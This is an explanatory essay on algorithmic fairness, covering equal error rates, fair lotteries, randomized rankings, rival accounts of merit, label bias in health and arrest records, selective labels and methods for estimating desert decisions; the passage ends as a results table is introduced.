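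Equalizing error rates across a short list of groups can leave them unequal within those groups. Suppose a court tries 100 innocent defendants from each of four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. It convicts 20 of the Black women, 20 of the white men and nobody else. The false positive rate is 10 percent for women, men, Black people and white people, but 20 percent for Black women and zero for Black men. The court could also equalize the rates for combinations of race and sex. But each further trait produces smaller groups, and once the groups are single people the theorem applies in full. The list has to stop somewhere, and choosing where requires a judgment about which inequalities matter in a particular society.

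### Equal claims and equal chances

Another source of the idea that people can be owed equal chances is the philosopher John Broome, who asked in *Selecting people randomly* (1984) when fairness requires choosing by chance among candidates for a good that cannot go to all of them. He later summed up his answer in the principle that "claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". A person has a claim to a good when one reason to give it to them is a duty owed to them. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, only one can receive it, but a lottery treats them equally in one respect by giving both the same chance.

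Piller argues in *Treating Broome Fairly* that many commentators have misread this as saying that a chance of a kidney is a substitute for a kidney. On his reading, the lottery partly satisfies the demand for equal treatment, not the loser's claim. Giving the kidney to neither patient would be perfectly fair, but doctors should not do this because the benefit of saving a life outweighs the loss of fairness.

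The courts that convict or acquit everybody are fair in this sense, which may seem a reason to doubt the theory. In *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, Wintein and Heilmann (2024) argue that fairness also has a non-comparative side. In their example, Romeo owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40 left. Paying them 10 and 30 is proportional, and so is paying them 5 and 15, but the second division needlessly gives both creditors less. An innocent defendant's claim to acquittal seems similar to Abram's claim to his money. It does not depend on how the court treats anyone else, so a court that convicts all innocent people still fails each of them.

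The philosopher Sune Holm used Broome's theory to defend equal error rates. In his example, general practitioners use an algorithm to decide which patients should see a specialist about diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Patients who have the disease have equal claims to a referral, and equal false negative rates seem to give them equal chances of one. Holm thought such claims depend on people's actual condition and not on what an algorithm predicts, so he preferred equal error rates to equal predictive values.

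Castro and Loi reply that a group's error rate is not the chance of an error for any particular member. Suppose the algorithm misses 20 percent of men with the disease and 20 percent of women with it. Once a patient's data are in the system, her result is settled, so her chance of a missed diagnosis is either 0 or 1, not 20 percent. In a kidney lottery, by contrast, each patient has a real chance of winning. This point, which is also the first step of the proof, defeats Holm's argument if "chance" means the objective probability for a particular person.

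The 20 percent can still be the right estimate for a patient who knows only that she has the disease, just as 10 percent was for the innocent defendant. *The Representative Individuals Approach to Fair Machine Learning* develops the related idea that we owe a person a suitable chance for a hypothetical representative of people like her, even if her own chance is 0 or 1. This idea explains why group rates matter, but it makes chances equal between representatives rather than between actual patients. A patient may wonder why a fair chance for her representative should console her.

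### Fairness without equal probabilities

Castro's *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* keeps Broome's theory but replaces probabilities with questions about what would have happened. If a hospital held a kidney lottery in a world where physical laws fix every result in advance, each patient's chance would be 0 or 1. The lottery would still differ from one that a doctor had rigged for a friend, because no loser in the honest lottery would have won by having friends at the hospital.

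The same test can apply to an admissions system. In Castro's example, a law school admits applicants whose predicted first-year grade average is above 3.7. A white man with a college average of 3.5 and an admission test score of 150 has a predicted average of 3.8, so he is admitted. The school then uses a causal model to estimate the likely record of a Black woman who is just as capable and conscientious. Because racism and sexism have lowered her grades and scores, her college average is 3.0 and her test score is 145, so the system predicts 3.5 and rejects her. If only capability and conscientiousness give an applicant a claim to a place, the two applicants have equal claims and the system is unfair.

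This comes close to causal equal protection and raises the same doubts about treating race as a cause. Read literally, it also makes every imperfect procedure unfair, just as the theorem implies. Castro says that a system should not respond to attributes that ground no claim, and for simplicity takes these to be traits such as race and gender. But test scores also ground no claim, because they are only signs of capability, and every imperfect procedure responds to signs of merit.

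Castro's second proposal considers how easily a mistake could have gone the other way. Suppose a school can judge applicants by their two best scores out of three tests or by their parents' education, and both methods are equally accurate overall. A capable applicant who had bad luck on the tests would have succeeded if a few things had gone slightly differently, while one whose parents left school early would fail in nearly any similar situation. Error rates don't capture this difference, so Castro treats them only as evidence of unfairness. The proposal also explains why the suspect without an alibi seems worse off than the victim of a freak coincidence.

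### A lottery between two candidates

Holm's critics showed that most procedures don't give people real chances. A decision-maker can create such chances on purpose. Suppose an employer has one job and two applicants, and the evidence makes it 60 percent likely that A is the more deserving and 40 percent likely that B is. An employer who always chooses A is right 60 percent of the time. An employer who holds a lottery at those odds is right when the lottery and the truth both favor A, or both favor B:

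0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

| Rule | Right choice overall | Chance for A, if A is more deserving | Chance for B, if B is more deserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Lottery at 60 to 40 | 52% | 60% | 40% |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The weighted lottery lowers accuracy by eight percentage points, but B is no longer certain to lose when B deserves the job. The more deserving person's chance still depends on whether she is A or B. Only the fair coin removes that difference, and it ignores the evidence. The lottery matches each candidate's chance to what the employer knows about merit, which is the most anyone can do without seeing merit itself.

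Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, treat this matching as what fairness requires. Their starting point is that if A has at least as much merit as B with probability ρ or more, a fair policy should treat A at least as well as B with probability ρ or more. For longer lists, they call a policy φ-fair if, for every person x and every position k,

P(policy ranks x in the top k) ≥ φ × P(x truly belongs in the top k).

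The number φ runs from 0 to 1. With the two applicants, the employer must use the 60 to 40 lottery if φ = 1 and may choose A every time if φ = 0. At φ = 0.5, B must have at least a 20 percent chance, and an employer who gives B exactly that is right 56 percent of the time.

Thompson sampling achieves φ = 1. The computer draws a possible merit for each person from the range the evidence allows, ranks people by the numbers drawn, and draws new numbers for the next ranking. For smaller values of φ, the decision-maker can switch at random between this ranking and the ordinary one. Singh and colleagues also give an optimization method that meets the same fairness requirement while losing less usefulness.

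They tested the idea on film ratings, treating a film's average rating as its merit and ranking 40 films of one genre from a tenth of the available ratings. Full fairness reduced a standard measure of ranking quality by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2 percent under the most extreme settings they tried. They then built a system that recommended papers to attendees of a 2020 computer science conference, where 213 users received the ordinary ranking and 248 the randomized one. Randomizing roughly halved the number of papers that hardly anyone saw, and lowered the Gini coefficient of the papers' exposure, a measure of inequality, from 0.330 to 0.300. Users in both groups looked at about 10.8 pages of recommendations.

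These results are encouraging but show less about jobs or benefits. Users of the ordinary ranking read an average of 3.7 abstracts each, against 2.7 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few users the experiment could easily have missed a real drop in reading. The stakes were also low, because a paper that one reader never sees may reach the next, whereas a person who loses a lottery for a job has lost the job. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a single draw is fair only before it takes place, and that outsiders can hardly verify that a one-time choice was random. They still prefer it to picking an applicant with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90, which they consider a random choice that merely looks defensible. Boyle had made a similar case to the Royal Statistical Society in 1997 in *Organizations selecting people*, arguing that a fair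 process treats people as equals if they are not measurably different.

Full fairness can make recommendations much worse when the evidence about one group is poor. Suppose a job portal has one excellent majority candidate and ten minority candidates. Its data show that one of the ten is slightly better than the majority candidate and the other nine are useless, but not which is which. A portal designed only to get good results recommends the majority candidate. At φ = 1, it must recommend each minority candidate a tenth of the time, so nine recommendations in ten are useless. Singh and colleagues use a case like this to show that the rule, like separation in lending, gives the portal a reason to learn more about the minority candidates. Until the portal does so, however, employers bear most of the harm. If the portal's probabilities reflect prejudice, the lottery will too.

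### Lotteries for scarce goods

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply Broome's theory to goods such as job interviews, medicines and places in training programs. They draw from it the conditions that people with stronger claims should have better chances and that a stronger claim should never completely override a weaker one. Choosing the top scorers breaks both conditions, since everyone below the cutoff gets the same chance of zero. A lottery that ignores the strength of claims breaks the first.

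Brad Hooker objects to the second condition. If one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save a finger, giving the second person even a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting it seems wrong. Piller agrees about such cases but denies that Broome's theory requires a lottery in them, because it would be very unfair if the far weaker claim won. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, goes further and considers the fairness of a lottery only after fairness in outcomes. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood argue that the right weights are almost impossible to calculate.

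These objections count most against lotteries that include everybody. Jain and colleagues also propose a partial lottery, which gives some places to the people with the highest scores and draws lots for the rest among people near the cutoff. They tested it on 2003 Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people who had received no assistance. The task was to pick the quarter most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year. When they selected the people with the highest scores, 63.3 percent of those selected did stay unemployed that long, averaged over three kinds of model. The partial lottery gave half the places to the top eighth and drew lots for the other half among the next quarter of the ranking, where each person had about an even chance. Accuracy dropped by only 0.8 percent.

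The drop was small because scores near the cutoff were poor predictors of who would remain unemployed, which is also why a lottery seems fair there. In another version, Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on different samples of the data. Anyone selected by all 11 got a place, and anyone selected by only some entered a weighted lottery. With one kind of model, this assigned 32 percent of the places by lot and reduced accuracy from 64.3 to 64.1 percent. Lotteries also make it less likely that many employers who share one screening system will all reject the same person.

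Human decisions are already somewhat random, since judges disagree with each other and even with their own earlier rulings. Jain and colleagues argue that this doesn't remove the need for deliberate randomization, because the existing randomness doesn't follow the strength of people's claims and social biases often concentrate the bad results on marginalized groups. In *The Equality of Lotteries*, Saunders similarly argues that there can be reason to prefer a deliberate lottery to a "natural" one.

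Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their proposal. Defendants do not compete for acquittals the way patients compete for a kidney, so a court can acquit every innocent person it identifies. A court that doubts a defendant's guilt therefore has no reason to draw lots. It can look for better evidence or demand more proof before it convicts, though a higher standard of proof will also let more guilty people go.

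## What counts as merit, and do the records measure it?

A decision-maker can give equally deserving people equal chances only after settling what makes someone deserving. Checking whether the chances were equal also requires records of who was deserving. Both steps are open to dispute because two accounts of merit can rank the same people in opposite orders, and records such as arrests or medical bills may understate merit more in one group than in another.

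### Rival accounts of merit

*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) compares theories of who should get what, using the example of an employment agency with too few places on a training program. The main definitions of merit lead to different answers about who should get a place.

| What counts as merit | Who has the strongest claim to a place |
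|---|---|
| Past acts or contribution | Jobseekers who have contributed most to public welfare |
| Need | Jobseekers with the fewest resources |
| Responsibility | Jobseekers who lost work through bad luck, not through their own choices |
| Future behavior | Jobseekers who would stay unemployed without training |

Even a single measure can support opposite choices. *From fair predictions to just decisions* (2022) gives the example of a university department that predicts each researcher's future h-index, a measure of publications and citations. The department picks the people with the highest predictions if it is awarding job interviews by desert, but those with the lowest if it is offering career support by need.

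The choice also affects which errors matter. Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, imagines a parole board that labels half of its white prisoners and half of its Black prisoners high-risk. In both groups, 90 percent of those labeled high-risk would reoffend. But among prisoners who would not reoffend, the board also labels 10 percent of the white prisoners and 17 percent of the Black prisoners high-risk. Someone most concerned with undeserved harm will object to that gap. Someone who thinks prisoners should answer only for their own conduct will instead compare those with similar prior convictions and ignore, say, their parents' education, even if it predicts reoffending well.

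### Does a future offense justify detention now?

Suppose a defendant would commit a robbery next month if a judge released her. One view is that she does not deserve detention today, because what people deserve depends on what they have done, and she has not robbed anyone. A judge who detains her then needs some other justification, such as protecting the public, and she loses her freedom for the sake of other people's safety.

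The opposing view is that she can already be accountable for the risk she poses. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, point out that the law punishes equally dangerous drunk drivers similarly, although only some cause an accident. Luck mostly determines which ones do, so the risk seems a better basis for punishment than the result.

The analogy has a weakness, because a drunk driver has already done something dangerous, whereas a defendant may have a high risk score for being 19 and living in a poor neighborhood. The analogy better supports detaining someone who has threatened a witness than detaining someone who merely resembles people who reoffended.

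Each position calls for a different comparison:

- If the future offense is what matters, we should compare people who would not reoffend, as critics of the COMPAS score did. This assumes that there is already a fact about what each person would do, and not only a chance.
- If present risk is what matters, we should compare people who are equally risky, as defenders of calibration do.
- If only past conduct matters, errors in predicting reoffending tell us nothing about desert, because risk alone never makes anyone deserve detention.

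### Do error rates suit only goods owed by desert?

Kuppler and colleagues argue that equal error rates make sense only when people receive goods because they deserve them. In their view, such criteria fail when the aim is equality, giving everyone enough, or giving priority to the worst off. (Philosophers call the second aim sufficiency, which has nothing to do with the statistical criterion of that name.)

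Kuppler and colleagues separate prediction from decision. They think the agency should predict as accurately as it can who will stay unemployed, and then apply a just rule for allocating places. Equal error rates require the agency to be equally accurate about men and women who will stay unemployed, but it may still misjudge people who will stay unemployed more often than people who will find work. Kuppler and colleagues see no reason why either group should face a higher risk of error, so they would give everyone the same chance of a correct prediction.

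But the two errors do different amounts of harm. Overlooking a woman who needs training may leave her without a job, while training someone who would have found work anyway wastes a place. An agency can reasonably accept more errors of the second kind to avoid the first. Courts make the same choice when they take more care to protect innocent people than to catch guilty ones, though Kuppler and colleagues leave punishment aside.

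The argument is stronger for equality. *From fair predictions to just decisions* describes three candidates, A, B and C, and two units of a good. A unit would improve A's situation by 2, B's by 3 and C's by 4. Giving the units to B and C produces the largest total gain, but giving them to A and C produces the most equal result because of where each candidate starts. If equality is the goal, whether B should receive a unit depends on how A and C are doing, so B has no fixed label, such as "innocent" or "needy", that we could check against the decision.

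Priority creates a smaller problem. A false negative rate counts every overlooked person equally, whether she is destitute or slightly short of money. Two groups could therefore have the same rate even though the people overlooked in one are far worse off. Fair equality of chances can handle this by comparing people who have the same level of need. The objection counts against yes-or-no labels and against applying error rates to equality, but it does not show that equally needy people lack a claim to equal chances.

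### Merit shaped by unequal opportunity

A person's qualifications depend partly on her schooling, family and neighborhood. Heidari and colleagues divide the influences on a person's outcome into circumstances, c, for which she is not accountable, and effort, e, which stands for everything for which she is. One version of equal opportunity, which they trace to Rawls, requires the same distribution of outcomes, F, for people with the same effort:

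F(u | c, e) = F(u | c′, e).

Like fair equality of chances, this becomes separation if the true label measures what people are accountable for. Heidari and colleagues warn that using separation this way assumes everyone with the same label is equally deserving, although the label may reflect past injustice. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) similarly points out that Rawls wanted equally talented babies to have equal life prospects, while machine learning researchers usually compare people only at the time they apply.

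The economist John Roemer proposes measuring effort by a person's rank among people with the same circumstances. If π is that rank, the requirement becomes

F(u | c, π) = F(u | c′, π).

In an example from Heidari and colleagues, Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. The first version gives Alice and Bob the same job prospects. Roemer's version gives Alice the same prospects as Ben, because each is the most educated applicant of their sex. It may also give Bob a worse job than Alice.

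Suppose unequal schooling caused the difference between the employer's two groups, whose average merits are 100 and 90. An applicant of merit 130 from the second group has the same rank in her group as one of merit 140 has in the first, so Roemer would treat them as equally deserving. The employer with the noisy test did the reverse and marked her down because of her group's lower average.

*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* describes an advantage of Roemer's method, which is that nobody has to work out how much of each qualification came from effort. But Bob could fairly object that he loses to Alice only because Ben studied longer. The method also seems reasonable for a scholarship, but a hospital hiring a surgeon has to care about how well she operates now, however she learned.

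When the good is help, unequal opportunity strengthens the claim of the people it disadvantages. Kuppler and colleagues argue that if discrimination makes it harder for women to find work, women deserve more support because they are not responsible for that difficulty. An agency that adjusted its predictions to remove the difference between men and women would hide the reason for helping women more.

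### The property, the record and the decision

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian distinguish three things that debates about fairness often conflate. The "construct space" contains the properties that ought to determine the decision, such as an applicant's perseverance. The "observed space" contains what someone has measured, such as her answers to a survey about perseverance. The "decision space" contains the possible results, such as admission or rejection. They define a procedure as fair if people who are close together in the construct space receive similar decisions.

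Nobody can check this directly, because nobody sees the construct space. Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions that people use instead:

- **What you see is what you get:** the measurements preserve the real similarities and differences between people, apart from small errors.
- **We're all equal:** the groups have nearly the same distribution of the property that matters, so large differences between their measurements come from the way somebody measured them.

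Suppose one group averages 1,100 on an admission test and another averages 1,000. If the scores accurately reflect ability, a college treats similar applicants similarly by using the same cutoff for everyone. If the two groups are equally able despite their scores, that cutoff excludes able members of the lower-scoring group, and the college should admit equal shares of both groups. But if the difference in ability is real, admitting equal shares means turning away members of the higher-scoring group who are abler than some of the people admitted. The scores are the same in every case, so the college cannot tell from them which policy is fair.

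Friedler and colleagues also allow a moral reading of the second assumption, in which the groups do differ in ability but the college should ignore the difference because its causes were outside the applicants' control. The mathematics is the same under both readings, but they need different support. Evidence about the test can help show whether it understates a group's ability, but whether a college should reward applicants' ability at the time of admission or the potential they had at birth depends on what merit is.

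### Health costs in place of health need

A well-known example of a misleading record comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers used commercial software to find patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex medical needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that prediction as a measure of need.

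The researchers had risk scores and medical records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large health system. According to the health policy foundation NIHCM, they compared patients' chronic conditions and biomarkers, such as laboratory results, by race at each level of predicted risk. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that among patients the software classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Because of unequal access to care, less money was spent on treating Black patients than on treating equally sick white patients, so Black patients' costs understated their need. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients who received extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

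The study is persuasive because the researchers had a second measure of need. That measure was also imperfect, since people who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the true gap could be larger. Some people would also say that merit here is better understood as the benefit a patient would get from the program, which is not quite the same as illness. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the company then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure.

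Leaving out information can also help when the label is faulty. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, built two models to predict future costs from a synthetic version of the same data. The larger one used 150 facts about each patient, and the smaller one used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every program size they tried, choosing patients with the smaller model would have enrolled more people who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. Past spending improves predictions of future spending partly because it predicts access to care.

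### Arrests in place of offenses

Criminal records raise the same problem, but there is rarely a second measure of who offended. Suppose that 20 percent of the people in each of two groups commit an offense. Police arrest 60 percent of the offenders in the first group and 30 percent in the second, and never arrest an innocent person. The recorded base rates are then 12 percent and 6 percent, so the first group appears to offend at twice the rate of the second. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) warns that a model built from such data would probably learn to discriminate, and that the actual rates usually cannot be measured.

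The direction of the error depends on the offense. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle that found higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did, partly because of where police concentrated their efforts. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* cites evidence that white offenders are somewhat more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for robbery and assault. An analyst therefore cannot correct every arrest record by the same amount.

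Knowing a person's neighborhood can make matters worse. Suppose the two groups live in separate neighborhoods of 1,000 people each, the same people offend again the following year, and we look only at those with no arrest so far.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| People with no arrest | 880 | 940 |
| Of these, offenders | 80 (9.1%) | 140 (14.9%) |
| Of these, arrested the next year | 48 (5.5%) | 42 (4.5%) |

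A clean record is better evidence of innocence where police catch more offenders. Among people with clean records, those in the heavily policed area are therefore less likely to offend, but a model that predicts arrests will rate them as higher risk. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general rule for models whose predictions are linear in an extra feature. Leaving the feature out gives better predictions of the true label if, with the other information held fixed, the feature is positively correlated with the recorded label and negatively correlated with the true one, or the reverse. If the record differs from the truth only by random noise, more information generally helps.

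They then used 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. Since nobody knew who had reoffended, they simulated offending under various assumptions. Leaving out the neighborhood improved predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest history, and worsened predictions if those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The arrest data could not show which assumption was right. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) uses the same example, with a statistical model that represents behavior and arrests separately.

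A faulty label also distorts any comparison of error rates. Suppose a risk score is applied to all 1,000 people in each area and flags 75 percent of offenders and 10 percent of innocent people in both, and that being flagged does not change an offender's chance of arrest. The score satisfies both separation and sufficiency, but an auditor who treats arrests as an accurate record of who offended will conclude that it satisfies neither.

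| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people flagged | 10% | 10% |
| People without an arrest flagged | 15.9% | 19.7% |
| Flagged people who offended | 65% | 65% |
| Flagged people whom police arrested | 39% | 20% |

The auditor's false positive rate is higher in the lightly policed area because more of the people without an arrest there are offenders, and the score correctly flags most of them. Suppose the auditor requires that rate to fall to 15.9 percent, while the score still flags 75 percent of offenders in both areas. The score can then flag only 5.6 percent of innocent people in the lightly policed area. The recorded error rates are now equal, but an innocent person in the heavily policed area is nearly twice as likely to be flagged as one in the lightly policed area. Equal error rates measured against a faulty label therefore do not show that a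 procedure treats equally deserving people equally.

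## How can merit be estimated when nobody observes it?

An arrest record can be wrong about a person, but many decisions leave no record of merit for the people turned down. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and an employer never sees how a rejected candidate would have done the job. Comparing the chances of equally deserving people therefore requires estimating merit, either by checking some people at random or by making assumptions about the rest.

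### Outcomes that only some people reveal

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. Labels are selective when a person's true outcome can be seen only after a particular decision about them. For example, a judge learns whether a defendant will return to court only by releasing her. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out that medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since 1983. It arises when only selected patients get the definitive test for a disease.

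Suppose a bank has lent to 600 of its last 1,000 applicants. It is considering a scoring model and wants to know how many reliable applicants, meaning people who would repay, the model would turn away.

| | Applicants | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Bank lent, model would accept | 500 | 480 |
| Bank lent, model would reject | 100 | 60 |
| Bank refused, model would accept | 100 | Unknown |
| Bank refused, model would reject | 300 | Unknown |

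Of the 540 borrowers who repaid, the model would have rejected 60, or 11 percent. But this figure leaves out the reliable applicants whom the bank refused, and the model would reject 300 of the 400 people the bank refused. If refused applicants would have repaid at the same rates as borrowers whom the model rates the same way, 180 of those 300 were reliable, as were 96 of the 100 the model would accept. The model would then reject 240 of all 816 reliable applicants, or 29 percent.

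D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting this problem as a graduate student advising a company on small loans. He could check the model when it rejected applicants whom loan officers had approved, because those borrowers had either repaid or defaulted, but he had no outcomes for applicants the officers had refused. If officers have refused one group more often than another, the recorded error rate may be further from the truth for that group, so comparing recorded rates between groups can hide a real difference or show a false one.

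### Checking people at random

The most direct remedy is to find out the truth about a random sample, including people the usual procedure would have passed over. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), for example, targets particular returns in most of its audits, but it also audits a random sample almost line by line to learn how much tax people underreport.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, combined nearly 72,000 random audits with records of 148 million returns and 780,000 audits. They concentrated on people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers. In this setting the outcome is an audit, and what might justify it is the amount a person has underreported. The chance of an audit for people of a given race who underreport a given amount is

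P(audit | race, amount) = P(amount | audit, race) × P(audit | race) / P(amount | race).

Ordinary audits are enough to estimate the first term on the right, but only random audits can be used to estimate the denominator, because it describes everyone of that race, not just the people the IRS suspected. Elzayn and colleagues found that Black claimants faced a higher audit rate than other claimants at every level of underreporting. Comparing audit rates at the same level of underreporting is close to a direct test of fair equality of chances.

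The researchers could also use the random audits to calculate what would happen if the IRS knew the truth about each return and audited the same share of claimants.

| How the IRS selects claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |

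The gap reverses when the target is all underreported tax rather than overclaimed credits. Random audits can reveal how much a taxpayer owes, but someone still has to decide which kind of underreporting justifies an audit.

Elzayn and colleagues had to estimate race from names and neighborhoods because the IRS does not record it, and even thorough audits miss some underreporting. Random audits are expensive and burden people who have done nothing wrong. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) puts the number of random audits at about 15,000 a year and reports that it has been falling and that there is pressure to cut it further.

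A bank could similarly lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse. A court has no comparable way to learn who is guilty, but researchers studying bail decisions can use the random assignment of cases to judges who release different shares of defendants.

### Ranges instead of single answers

Without a random sample, the bank can still work out the best and worst cases. If the 100 refused applicants whom the model would approve would all have repaid, and none of the other 300 would have, the model turns away 60 of 640 reliable applicants. In the opposite case, it turns away 360 of 840. The model therefore turns away between 9 and 43 percent of reliable applicants, whatever the loan officers knew.

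This range is justified but too wide to be of much use, and a modest assumption narrows it. Loan officers may have noticed unrecorded warning signs, so refused applicants might have repaid less often than borrowers with the same model rating. If their repayment rate would have been 0 to 20 percentage points lower, the error rate is between 24 and 30 percent.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, developed this approach for error rates and many other measures, and applied it to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. In an analysis that ignored unrecorded information, a credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then calculated how much refused and accepted applicants would have to differ for that gap to disappear. This seems more useful than a single corrected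 figure, because people who know the bank can judge whether a difference of that size is plausible.

Reliability is harder to estimate for applicants without a credit history if no officer has ever lent to such people, because there are no similar borrowers to compare them with. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that standard corrections for selection often fail for reasons like this, even when the data contain everything the experts knew. They suggest using cases in which experts consistently agree to help fill in the missing outcomes. That is sensible when doctors agree that a patient is healthy, but loan officers may agree because they share a prejudice. Filling the gaps with a model's predictions has a similar drawback, because the model's errors distort the measured unfairness. *Long-term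 Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) analyzes this distortion.

A few conclusions need no assumptions about the people whose outcomes are missing. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap in approval rates. In some cases the observed data alone show that a procedure is inefficient. They can then construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Using approval rates helps because comparing them doesn't require knowing who was reliable, as checking separation does.

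A randomized trial can also show which of two procedures turns away more reliable people, without identifying them. Suppose a bank randomly sends 1,000 applicants to officers who see a model's advice and another 1,000 to officers who don't. The advised officers approve 500 people, of whom 450 repay, and the others approve 450, of whom 420 repay. Both sets of applicants should contain about the same number of reliable people, so the advised officers turned away about 30 fewer of them. They also lent to 20 more people who defaulted. D'Amour explains this result, which comes from work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, and adds that the trial can't show exactly how the model would perform on its own, since it would approve some people whom the officers refused. The trial also gives only the difference between the two groups' error counts, not their error rates, which would require knowing the total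 number of reliable applicants.

### The desert decision

Loans and tax returns have outcomes that someone could eventually check, but in hiring, the only label may be the employer's own decision. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows that models trained on past human evaluations can inherit and amplify bias. In *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026) try to infer the decisions people deserved from biased ones.

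They call the deserved decision the desert decision, Y*. It is the decision that a person's actions, efforts or abilities entitle her to, and Zhang and colleagues equate it with the decision she would have received in the absence of unfairness. The actual decision is Y, and both equal 1 if the decision is favorable. Let G be 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for the disadvantaged group, and let V be everything else in a person's file. V consists of one yes-or-no feature, Z, and the remaining features, W. The method rests on three assumptions, where ⊥ means "is independent of":

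1. Among people with the same file, group makes no difference to what they deserve: Y* ⊥ G | V.
2. Errors run in one direction. Disadvantaged people never receive a favorable decision they don't deserve, and advantaged people never miss one they do deserve: P(Y = 1 | Y* = 0, G = 0, V) = 0 and P(Y = 0 | Y* = 1, G = 1, V) = 0. The opposite errors can happen, but not with certainty.
3. Z helps predict what people deserve but does not affect the bias. Among people with the same G and W, Z is related to Y*, but once Y* is fixed as well, Z tells us nothing more about Y: Z ⊥ Y | (G, W, Y*).

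Suppose Z is 1 for a strong file and 0 for a weak one, and ignore W. Let τ₁ and τ₀ be the shares of people with strong and weak files who deserve acceptance. Let α be the share of deserving disadvantaged people who are nonetheless refused, and β the share of undeserving advantaged people who get in anyway. In the notation r₀₁ for an observed acceptance rate, the first subscript is the group and the second is the strength of the file. The assumptions imply

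r₀₀ = τ₀(1 − α), r₀₁ = τ₀₁(1 − α) with τ₀₁ = τ₁,

r₁₀ = β + τ₀(1 − β), r₁₁ = β + τ₁(1 − β).

These are four equations with four unknowns, and Zhang and colleagues prove that they have a single solution. The deserved rates are τ₀ = K × r₀₀ and τ₁ = K × r₀₁, where

K = (r₁₁ − r₁₀) / [r₀₁(1 − r₁₀) − r₀₀(1 − r₁₁)].

Suppose 20 percent of people with weak files and 50 percent of people with strong files deserve acceptance. The decision-maker refuses 40 percent of deserving disadvantaged people and accepts 10 percent of undeserving advantaged people. An analyst who doesn't know these percentages sees only the last two columns of the table.

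| File | Deserve acceptance | Accepted, disadvantaged | Accepted, advantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Strong | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The formula gives K = 0.27 / (0.30 × 0.72 − 0.12 × 0.45) = 0.27 / 0.162 = 5/3. Multiplying 0.12 and 0.30 by 5/3 recovers the deserved rates of 0.2 and 0.5.

The method works because each group's bias leaves one ratio unchanged. Discrimination lowers both acceptance rates in the disadvantaged group by the same factor, so strong files are still accepted 2.5 times as often as weak ones, which is the deserved ratio. Favoritism lowers both refusal rates in the advantaged group by the same factor, so the refusal rate for strong files is still 0.625 times the rate for weak ones (0.45/0.72). Only deserved acceptance rates of 0.2 for weak files and 0.5 for strong files fit both ratios.

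Zhang and colleagues measure overall unfairness as θ, the probability that the actual decision differs from the deserved one. If each combination of group and file is equally common, θ is about 10 percent in the example.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, in which they knew what everyone deserved. They compared it with four methods that start from the actual decisions. The table gives the probability that each method scores a randomly chosen person with a favorable decision above a randomly chosen person with an unfavorable one. Guessing would give 0.5. The figures are for samples of 4,000 people, with all three assumptions true.

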